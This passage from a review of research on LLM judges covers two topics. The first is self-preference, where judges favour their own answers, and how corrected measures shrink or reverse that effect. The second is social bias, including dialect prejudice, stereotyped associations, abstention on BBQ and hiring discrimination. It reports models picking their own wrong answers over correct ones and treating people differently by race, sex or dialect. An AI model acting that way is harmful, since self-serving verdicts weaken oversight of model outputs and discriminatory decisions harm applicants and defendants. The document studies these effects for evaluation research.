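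Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of the mathematics comparisons. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time.

The remaining cases are the worrying ones. For these the researchers calculate

harmful self-preference = times the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one / times its own answer is wrong and the rival's is correct

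In mathematics this share rose from 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, and on the exam questions from 53.7% to 73.5%. The larger model was wrong less often, but when it was wrong it was more likely to choose its own answer. The 86.2% is shaky, however, because it gives all seven rivals equal weight, although a strong model seldom loses to the weak ones and the figures for those rivals therefore rest on few cases. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 53% of the time.

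### The same mistake by another author

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests count ordinary errors as self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly will probably also misjudge other answers to it. A model that works out 7 × 8 as 54 is likely to accept 54 from any writer, and a model that can't work out an answer may choose at random. In both cases it will often pick its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to authorship.

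To isolate authorship, they replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question by another model. The correct answer on the other side stays the same. Then

excess = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the other model's wrong answer)

If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being the better one and gives the other model's wrong answer a 50% chance, its excess preference for its own answer is 10 points. An earlier test would have reported the full 60%.

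The researchers applied this correction to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, including the two above. On average it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The judges were also about as uncertain when judging another model's mistakes as when judging their own, which fits the view that difficulty causes much of the effect.

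The average reduction of 89.6% doesn't show the difference between strong and weak models. It matches a plain mean of the percentage reductions in the 50 tests outside news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the corrected score fell below zero, and they pull the average up. Llama 3.2 3B's reduction on the exam questions, for instance, was 167%. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the measured self-preference remained.

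The increase with model size also remains, at least in the Qwen2.5 family. The figures in the table are in percentage points. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and three other models judged which answer to each was better.

| Qwen2.5 model | Exam questions, uncorrected | Exam questions, excess | Mathematics, excess | Programming, excess | AlpacaEval, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | – | – | – | – | −0.2 |
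| 1.5 billion | – | – | – | – | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 53.9 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 52.8 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 67.6 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| 72 billion | 62.0 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 | – |

The rise is fairly steady on the exam questions and AlpacaEval. It is less steady in mathematics, partly because the larger models made so few mistakes that the 72-billion-parameter model's figure comes from just 20 examples. Not all other model families follow the pattern. On the exam questions, the excess for Llama models rose from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to 7.3 and 23.3 for two 70-billion models, but in mathematics it was below zero for all four Llama models. Gemma 2's excess in mathematics was close to zero at both 9 and 27 billion parameters.

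Part of the excess could still come from agreement on the answer rather than favouritism. A judge that chose option B on an exam question will rate an argument for B above one for C, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the substitute had to reach the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three subjects, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12. The judges evidently favour their own versions for some reason besides agreement on the answer, though that reason could be the style of the explanation.

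The 2024 result on news summaries did not hold after the correction. GPT-4's excess was −18 points on one collection and −23 on the other, and GPT-3.5's was about as low. But the match only ensures that both summaries lost to the same rival, not that they were equally bad. GPT-4's substitutes included the newer DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and their rejected summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, but they remove much of the support for the claim that it favours them.

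### Why one study found that larger models are fairer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had reached the opposite conclusion about size. They compared the win rate that a judge gave its own answers with the win rate that a panel of three other models gave the same answers:

self-preference = win rate according to the judge − win rate according to the panel

In one study, each Qwen2.5 model judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The self-preference score was 41.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. The researchers recommended using larger models as judges.

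A weak judge can get a high score without any self-preference. Suppose a small model writes answers that deserve to win 8% of the time, but it judges by tossing a coin. It will give itself a win rate of 50%, so its score will be 42 points. The reanalysis suggests that this is roughly what happened. The 0.5-billion model gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of being better, and gave other models' inferior answers practically the same chance. Once this effect is removed, the trend reverses, as the last column of the table shows.

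The advice to use a larger judge may still be sound, because larger judges make fewer mistakes of every kind, and a judge that picks at random is useless even if it is impartial. But when a larger judge is wrong, it is somewhat more likely than a smaller one to favour its own output.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant for open-ended questions, where no answer is simply wrong. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and had two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They used the average of all these scores as the measure of an answer's quality, and counted two answers to the same question as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points of each other.

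Each of the twenty models then judged the equal pairs that included one of its own answers, once in each order. The share of pairs on which it chose its own answer both times is ρ. The same model also judged equal pairs written by other models. In each of these, the researchers named one answer as the target in advance, and ρ_null is the share on which the judge chose the target both times. The bias is

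β = ρ − ρ_null

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, stuck with its own answer on 74.1% of pairs and with the target on 43.4%, so its β is 0.307.

Seventeen of the twenty models showed a statistically significant bias, eight towards themselves and nine towards their rivals. The last column below comes from a separate competence check, in which each model chose between answers that differed by at least 2.5 points.

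| Judge | Keeps choosing its own answer (ρ) | Keeps choosing the target (ρ_null) | β | Picks the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +0.181 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +0.090 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
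| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −0.060 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Llama 3.2 3B isn't impartial, even though it has the β closest to zero of the twenty judges and would rank as the fairest on that score alone. It almost never kept its choice when the answers swapped places, so it had hardly any stable preferences, for its own answers or for others. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

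Among the thirteen models that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, neither size nor general ability predicts the self-preference score. Six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian judges", though the test gives no evidence that they favour themselves strategically.

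DeepSeek's models give the cleanest comparison between generations. V3-0324 and the later V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, yet β rose from 0.024 to 0.226. The two models differ in training and in part of their architecture, so those differences must explain the rise. So a newer model can judge its own work less neutrally than an older one of the same size from the same developer.

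### What the equal-quality test can't separate

As defined, the baseline ρ_null cannot remove general tastes, such as a liking for long or formatted answers, although that is its purpose. Either answer in a pair by other models can serve as the target, and a judge can consistently prefer only one of the two. So ρ_null is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and it should not exceed roughly 50% whatever the judge likes. Subtracting it does correct for judges that keep changing their verdict.

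A judge that always prefers bulleted lists and always writes them will get a clearly positive β if its rivals write plain prose half the time, even though authorship plays no part in its choices. It will choose its own answer on every pair against prose. On pairs between two rivals, the target has the list as often as the other answer does, so the baseline stays low. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could have a similar cause, if the model prefers a style it doesn't use.

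The "equal" pairs are also equal only according to the two benchmark judges' scores. The judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defines a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable agreement for pairs chosen to be close, but some "equal" pairs may still differ in quality.

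Some individual scores also look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.5-Air scored near chance even on pairs with a clear winner, which is hard to believe of such capable models. Perhaps the prompt did not suit them, since it asked for a single letter. The study's overall scores are safer to use than its breakdown by type of task, because two tables in the breakdown give conflicting scores for the same models.

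### The newest judges still favour themselves

The models above date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested a newer group on medicine: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two Qwen models. All eight answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without seeing who had written them and with the order shuffled. For each answer the researchers computed

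rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the model's bias is +2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model that writes well isn't counted as biased just for ranking its own answer highly.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. The bias also appeared when the judges had no list of criteria. In 200 simulated patient consultations, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation.

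Each developer contributed a stronger and a cheaper model, and both kinds showed the bias. The method does not establish why. A model that recommends a certain drug will probably also rate that recommendation highly in someone else's answer, and the study used nothing like the substitute answers that Roytburg and colleagues used. If the judges favoured their own name, labelling each answer with the model that wrote it should have strengthened the bias, but the labels weakened it slightly, by 0.094 places. This suggests that the bias comes from shared standards and style, although developers may also have trained these models not to favour themselves openly.

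*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. This removes the effect of qualities that all models overrate, such as length. The difference was still positive for most combinations of judge and writing model.

Models that judge both images and text show the bias too. Every model tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured its own output to some degree. The effect was strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and fairly weak in the older GPT-4o, so the newer model was again the less neutral one. Judges also tended to favour related models. In nine of twelve combinations of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output. A related model is therefore a poor choice for an independent judge.

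### What reduces it

If shared style causes much of the bias, making the answers look alike should reduce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. On their measure, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 in Llama 3.1 70B. They also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same example conversations. These scored 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained separately. However, the weakness of the measure affects these figures too. Rewriting may bring two answers closer in quality as well as style, which would lower the score even of a judge that guesses.

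Another remedy is to break the verdict into parts. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five choices deciding the verdict. A familiar style may sway an overall impression, but it should have less influence on a narrow question such as which answer is more accurate. In four models with high scores, β fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for most of this, with a reduction of 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only 10% to 20%, depending on how the average was calculated. The judges remained about as good at spotting a clearly better answer, so the main drawback is longer verdicts.

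Detailed criteria alone do not stop judges from favouring their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when the judge only has to answer yes or no to each objective criterion.

The evidence on reasoning is divided. In the tests with checkable answers, a judge that wrote out its reasoning sided with its own mistakes less often. For mathematics, Chen, Wei and colleagues reported these rates of harmful self-preference:

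| Base model | Verdict only | Step-by-step reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The last column comes from different versions of the models, which had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and judged their own, different answers, so it reflects training as well as time spent reasoning. The middle column is the fairer test because the model and its answers stay the same. The benefit was smaller on exam questions, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 48.1% to 41.2%.

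Reasoning could reduce a judge's mistakes of every kind, so the substitute test matters here as well. Roytburg and colleagues repeated it with step-by-step reasoning and called the benefit inconsistent. Excess scores fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, including all five on exam questions. In mathematics they rose in three of five, and Qwen2.5-7B's doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points. The individual changes are uncertain because the runs with and without reasoning cover very different numbers of mistakes, 148 against 29 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics.

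On open-ended questions, there is little sign that reasoning reduces self-preference. When Yang and colleagues tried to correct four models, asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised β slightly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.124 and the ordinary version 0.090, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B and found 2.6 points of self-preference in the ordinary one, 4.8 in one reasoning version and 0.6 in another. Reasoning may help most when the judge can check an answer and discover its own mistake, which may not be possible when it is choosing between two acceptable essays.

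## Social groups: stereotypes and prejudicial cues in larger and newer models

A judge that favours long answers or its own writing misjudges texts, but one that reacts to prejudicial cues may treat a person worse because of race, sex or dialect. Researchers use the term "social bias" for several things. Some measure which associations a model has learned, such as a link between nursing and women. Others measure whether the model relies on those associations when it chooses between two people, or whether a sign of someone's group changes a decision about that person. A larger model has usually learned more associations, because it has learned more of everything in its training text, but it need not act on them. The effect of size therefore depends heavily on the task.

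### Early findings: fewer errors, more prejudice

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) examined whether larger models had stronger gender stereotypes about occupations, using three model families, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5. Larger models had higher bias scores when completing sentences about someone's occupation. In a second test, Winogender, the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse told the visitor that he would bring the medicine", "he" is the nurse, but a model that associates nurses with women may choose the visitor. Larger models made fewer mistakes on this test, but a greater share of their mistakes matched the stereotype.

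Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose a small model makes 40 mistakes, 22 of them stereotyped, and a large one makes 10, 8 of them stereotyped. The large model makes far fewer stereotyped mistakes, but they make up 80% of its mistakes, compared with 55% for the small model. Which model is more biased depends on whether we count mistakes or measure the share that are stereotyped, and later studies disagree partly because they use different measures.

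In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models show prejudice when race isn't mentioned. They gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 short texts in African American English or Standard American English. A pair might be "he be working late" and "he usually works late". The models then described the writer, suggested a job or decided a hypothetical criminal case. Compared with speakers of Standard American English, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, convicted them more often (68.7% of cases against 62.1%) and chose the death penalty for them more often (27.7% against 22.8%).

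Larger models understood the dialect better and spoke more favourably of black people when asked about them directly, but they were more prejudiced against the dialect. Training on human preferences also improved the models' direct answers but did not remove the hidden prejudice. So a test that names the group can miss prejudice that appears when the group is only implied. The newest model in the study is GPT-4, so the result may not hold for 2026 models.

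Dialect can also affect reward models, which score text to train other models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences less often on texts in African American English, by about 4 percentage points on average, and frequently scored these texts lower than their counterparts in mainstream English. A model trained with these scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

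### What models have learned about men and women

The steadiest rise with size in recent work concerns learned associations. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in 30 European languages. Their sentences express 16 stereotypes, for example that women are emotional or that men are leaders, and each has a masculine and a feminine version. In English, the difference is in the words that follow: "I am emotional," he said, or she said. In Slovak, the adjective itself changes. The model doesn't answer a question. Instead, the researchers take the average probability per token that it assigns to each version and calculate

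masculine share = probability of the masculine version / sum of the two probabilities

stereotype rate = average masculine share for male stereotypes / average masculine share for female stereotypes

The division is necessary because models are often biased toward masculine forms whatever the sentence is about. If the share is 0.66 for male stereotypes and 0.55 for female ones, the rate is 1.2, where 1 means no stereotyping.

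The rate rose with size in every model family where sizes could be compared. The strongest associations were of women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and of men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Further training to follow instructions did not reliably weaken these associations and strengthened them in some models.

The largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the models that companies mostly use as judges. Part of the trend is probably due to better command of language. Models generally had higher rates in the languages they officially support, and a model that handles Slovenian poorly is unlikely to have learned Slovenian stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues caution that such measures do not predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use.

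Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, studied a task closer to ordinary use, and found no rise with size. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Three other models then recorded whatever further traits the story gave the character. Two traits counted as associated if the link was statistically significant and

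P(second trait, given the first) / P(second trait) ≥ 2

For instance, if 10% of all characters work in the arts but 25% of non-binary characters do, the ratio is 2.5. A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged which associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 disproportionately made characters in business, finance or law Jewish. The median count was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones, so there was no clear trend with size. Models that users rank higher on Chatbot Arena tended to have slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48. This may be because better models write more detailed stories, since a story that never mentions religion can't add a religious association to the count.

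The totals also depend on what the panel considered harmful. For example, it included the association between low income and little education, which all 23 models produced and which is also a real statistical pattern. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% of BBQ questions correctly but had 38 harmful associations in its stories, so a nearly perfect BBQ score doesn't mean that a model has stopped using stereotypes. Explicitly telling models not to rely on stereotypes reduced harmful associations, while a general request to focus on fairness and objectivity made no clear difference.

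### One person at a time, or two side by side

Whether bias grows with size can depend on how the researcher asks the question. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted existing tests into two designs. In the isolated design, the model considers one person at a time. A school needs a maths teacher, and the model says yes or no to hiring Mary, then separately yes or no to hiring James. In the comparative design, it must choose between Mary and James. The prompt gives no evidence that either is better. The researchers asked each comparative question in both orders and sampled 25 answers to every prompt. For both designs they calculated

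parity gap = average of [P(favours one side) − P(favours the other)]

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning equal treatment.

Suppose a model says yes to Mary 90% of the time and to James 88% of the time. The isolated gap is 0.02. If it picks Mary in 80% of direct comparisons, the comparative gap is 0.6. A slight preference has little effect when the model can approve both people, but it can decide almost every case when the model must choose between two otherwise equal people. Answer order likewise matters most when two answers are about equally good.

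The difference between the designs was large. On DiscrimEvalGen, a test in which someone receives an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women when it compared people and 0.00 when it considered them separately. The designs no longer differed significantly when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

Marcuzzi and colleagues correlated parameter count with the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, across twelve models from families with at least two sizes. With only twelve models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

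| Test | Gender, compared | Gender, alone | Race, compared | Race, alone | Religion, compared | Religion, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| RedditBias | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| DecodingTrust | 0.33 | −0.35 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

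Nine of the fifteen correlations are significant when models compare people or statements, but only one of fifteen is when models consider each person or statement alone. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that scaling makes comparative bias worse. The results suggest that larger models have stronger preferences, though this doesn't always mean they are more prejudiced.

On DiscrimEvalGen, which has the highest correlations for gender and race, the models tended to favour women, so the correlation of 0.82 probably means that larger models favour women more strongly, the reverse of traditional discrimination. On StereoSet and RedditBias, the models mostly judged the sentence that goes against a stereotype to be the more unusual one. A larger model might do so because it has learned more accurately what people commonly say, without agreeing with it or acting on it. BBQ, which most directly tests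 whether a model assumes something about a person without evidence, shows no significant correlation with size in either design. All these runs also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which itself affected the results.

The same study includes four Qwen models of similar total size, which allows a comparison between generations. The table gives their comparative gender gaps, first with the usual prompt and then with an instruction to answer at random.

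| Model | StereoSet, usual | StereoSet, random | RedditBias, usual | RedditBias, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

With the usual prompt, the preference hardly changed over four generations, but in the newer models it mostly disappeared when the prompt told them to choose at random. They may still not be choosing at random, because each question appears in both orders and a model that always picked the first option would also have a gap of zero. The newer models in this family seem to follow instructions better, but this reduces the preference only when the prompt includes the instruction.

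Marcuzzi and colleagues advise practitioners to assess people one at a time where possible. However, judges on Tampered ML became less accurate when they scored each plan separately. Separate assessment can also become a hidden comparison if the employer then interviews only the highest scorers.

### Looking fair by declining to answer

BBQ lets a model answer "unknown", which can hide a lot about the model's behaviour. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used BBQ to test ten small models from three families, with five differently worded prompts. It measured how often each model was right, gave a biased answer, rightly said "unknown", and said "unknown" although the text contained the answer.

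Accuracy rose with size in every family. In Qwen3 it went from 49.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 68.3% at 1.7 billion, 85.6% at 4 billion and 89.3% at 8 billion. Gemma 3 went from 39.4% at 1 billion to 91.9% at 12 billion, and SmolLM2 from 32.3% at 135 million to 43.3% at 1.7 billion. A model that guessed at random would get 33%, and one that always answered "unknown" would get 50%, slightly more than the smallest Qwen3.

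Paxton and colleagues report that bias, unlike accuracy, followed no simple trend with size. But their detailed bias figures mostly show the effect of storing the models at lower precision, which concerns inference speed rather than size. Qwen3-8B was wrong on fewer than 11% of questions, so it can't have made stereotyped mistakes on more than that, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model was wrong on about half. A larger model may well make fewer stereotyped mistakes in total even if the stereotyped share of its mistakes stays the same or rises, as in the 2022 study.

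The researchers then took the questions to which a model had answered "unknown" and asked them again without that option, so the model had to name one of the two people. A model with no leaning should name each person about half the time. The models showed clear leanings, especially on questions about race and social class, and the leanings differed more between types of question than between models. Two wordings of the prompt gave similar results, with correlations of 0.96 for negative questions and 0.89 for the others.

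The effect of size in this test is hard to interpret. In many categories, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models gave more anti-stereotyped answers to negative questions and more stereotyped answers to the other questions. In the example of the girl and boy who stay behind after a maths class, the usual definitions of these terms imply that a larger model would name the boy more often, both when asked who is bad at maths and when asked who is good at it. This looks more like a tendency to avoid naming the girl at all than a growing association between girls and being bad at maths.

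Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, point out that BBQ's annotations mark the stereotyped group, not the stereotyped answer, and that the two differ when the question is positive. If Paxton and colleagues scored answers by group, their result instead means that the larger models more often named the girl as good at maths, and favoured her on both questions. Either way, the comparison between sizes is also weakened because each model faced only the questions on which it had abstained, so models of different sizes answered different sets.

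Forced choices matter because many real uses don't offer an "unknown" option. A model that ranks ten applicants has to put someone first, so preferences that stay hidden when it abstains on BBQ can affect the outcome.

How often a model abstains also depends on the form of the question. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to their comparisons, ten models chose it on 81% to nearly 100% of BBQ questions about gender but on no more than 20% of StereoSet questions. When the models did choose another answer on StereoSet, their preference was about as strong as it had been without the option to abstain. The models may have learned to abstain on questions that resemble BBQ, which has been public since 2021, but not on questions about stereotypes in general.

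### The same questions with pictures

Rezaei and colleagues tested whether this caution carries over to images. They turned BBQ's ambiguous scenarios into pictures of two people who differ in one respect, such as age or apparent wealth, and asked 23 open models the usual questions. The correct answer is always "unknown", so the score is the percentage of "unknown" answers. The table shows two of the model families.

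| Model | Parameters | Text only | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 90.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 93.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1 billion | 71.0 | 26.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 billion | 85.2 | 56.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 billion | 87.5 | 42.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 billion | 90.9 | 38.4 |

In text, scores rose with size in both families. With images, Qwen2.5-VL also improved with size, but InternVL3.5 peaked at 8 billion parameters and then got worse. (A 30-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time scored 78.5.) Newer models did not always do better either. Qwen3.6-35B had the highest text score, 95.6, but scored only 54.2 with images.

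Seven of the models were 90% to 93% accurate when asked which person looked wealthier, older and so on, so misreading the images doesn't explain the results. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 92.6% of the time, yet it answered "unknown" to only 8% of the bias questions. When models named a person, the answer fitted the stereotype 77% of the time on average across the text and image tests.

The benchmark has no questions for which "unknown" is wrong, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Some of Qwen2.5-VL's improvement could therefore come from abstaining more often. Even so, the InternVL3.5 results show that a habit learned in text may not extend to pictures, however large the model.

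### Judging an answer that states the writer's identity

Unlike these tests, JudgeBiasBench involves judging the quality of someone's work. Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer in its gender and race tests. The table gives bias sensitivity rates in percent.

| Judge | Gender | Race | All twelve cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
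| o4-mini | 18.9 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The newer o4-mini resists most cues far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its rates for gender and race are higher. Each rate rests on only 200 to 300 verdicts, so chance could easily produce gaps of three or four points, and the higher rates don't show that o4-mini is more prejudiced. They do show that a judge can improve greatly on citations, confident tone and false detail without any visible improvement on identity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 had lower rates than GPT-3.5-Turbo on both cues, though by smaller margins than on the benchmark as a whole.

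Reward models were often worse. One built on a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts when the better answer mentioned race. Among reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this rate ranged from about 20% to 55%, so training makes a large difference even at a fixed size.

But do these figures measure prejudice? An answer about decimals that opens with "I am black" is odd. The statement has nothing to do with the question, and if the judge assumes that an AI wrote the answer, it is also false. A judge could mark the answer down for either reason and would react in the same way to "I am left-handed". Zhou and colleagues describe no control sentence of this kind. A better measure would subtract one rate from another:

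prejudice = rate with "I am black" − rate with "I am white"

If both statements reversed 20% of the verdicts, the difference would be zero and the judge would be reacting against irrelevant openings in general. The race statement reversed a higher share of verdicts than the gender statement for 16 of the 18 judges, so the content probably matters somewhat, but even this could reflect how unusual each statement sounds.

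The benchmark's filter makes the true effect harder to estimate. Of the 500 gender pairs, 327 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro's check, as did 297 of the 500 race pairs. Gemini's choices will have differed from some of the human preferences even without the identity statements. But a short statement of identity can't make an answer much worse, so many of the discarded pairs may be ones where the statement changed Gemini's judgment. If so, the published rates understate the effect on other judges.

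The design also can't detect favouritism towards the groups it names. Since the statement always appears in the better answer, a judge that gives extra credit to women or black writers will keep choosing that answer and look unbiased. This gap is serious because recent studies of hiring have repeatedly found this kind of favouritism.

### Hiring decisions

Audits of hiring usually change only the signs of an applicant's race or sex on a résumé, most often the name. Their results point in opposite directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that three screening models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%, and that Black men fared worst. These models convert each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and rank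 the résumés by how closely the lists match, rather than writing a verdict.

Models that answer in words have tended to show the opposite bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) had Claude 2 make yes-or-no decisions in 70 kinds of scenario, such as loans and job offers. The model favoured women and people who were not white, but disadvantaged older people. In the résumé comparisons by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini also chose women slightly more often than men. One likely reason for the difference is that developers train conversational models to avoid offensive or discriminatory statements, and this training may overcorrect. The screening models in the 2024 study serve a different purpose and may not have had comparable training.

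Simple instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the bias in Claude 2. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt resembles a real job search. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models with up to 27 billion parameters. With a short, artificial prompt, the models treated applicants almost equally. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

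With these details, the interview rates of otherwise similar applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. Every significant bias favoured black applicants over white ones or women over men. Removing names would not fully solve the problem, because the models could also infer race from details such as an applicant's college.

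The demand for only the best candidates may explain part of this result. When the standard is low, a model can approve nearly every qualified applicant, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. A higher standard puts many applicants close to the line, where a small preference can decide whether they pass. This would also explain how bias can appear even when the model considers one person at a time, which Marcuzzi and colleagues found safer.

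A preference for a disadvantaged group is still a response to a prejudicial cue. American employment law protects applicants of every race and both sexes, and an employer who believes the model is neutral has not chosen the preference. But the direction of the preference does affect how much progress to expect, because the hiring bias of recent conversational models isn't simply left over from the old prejudice in their training text. Further training against that prejudice may not remove the bias and could make it stronger.

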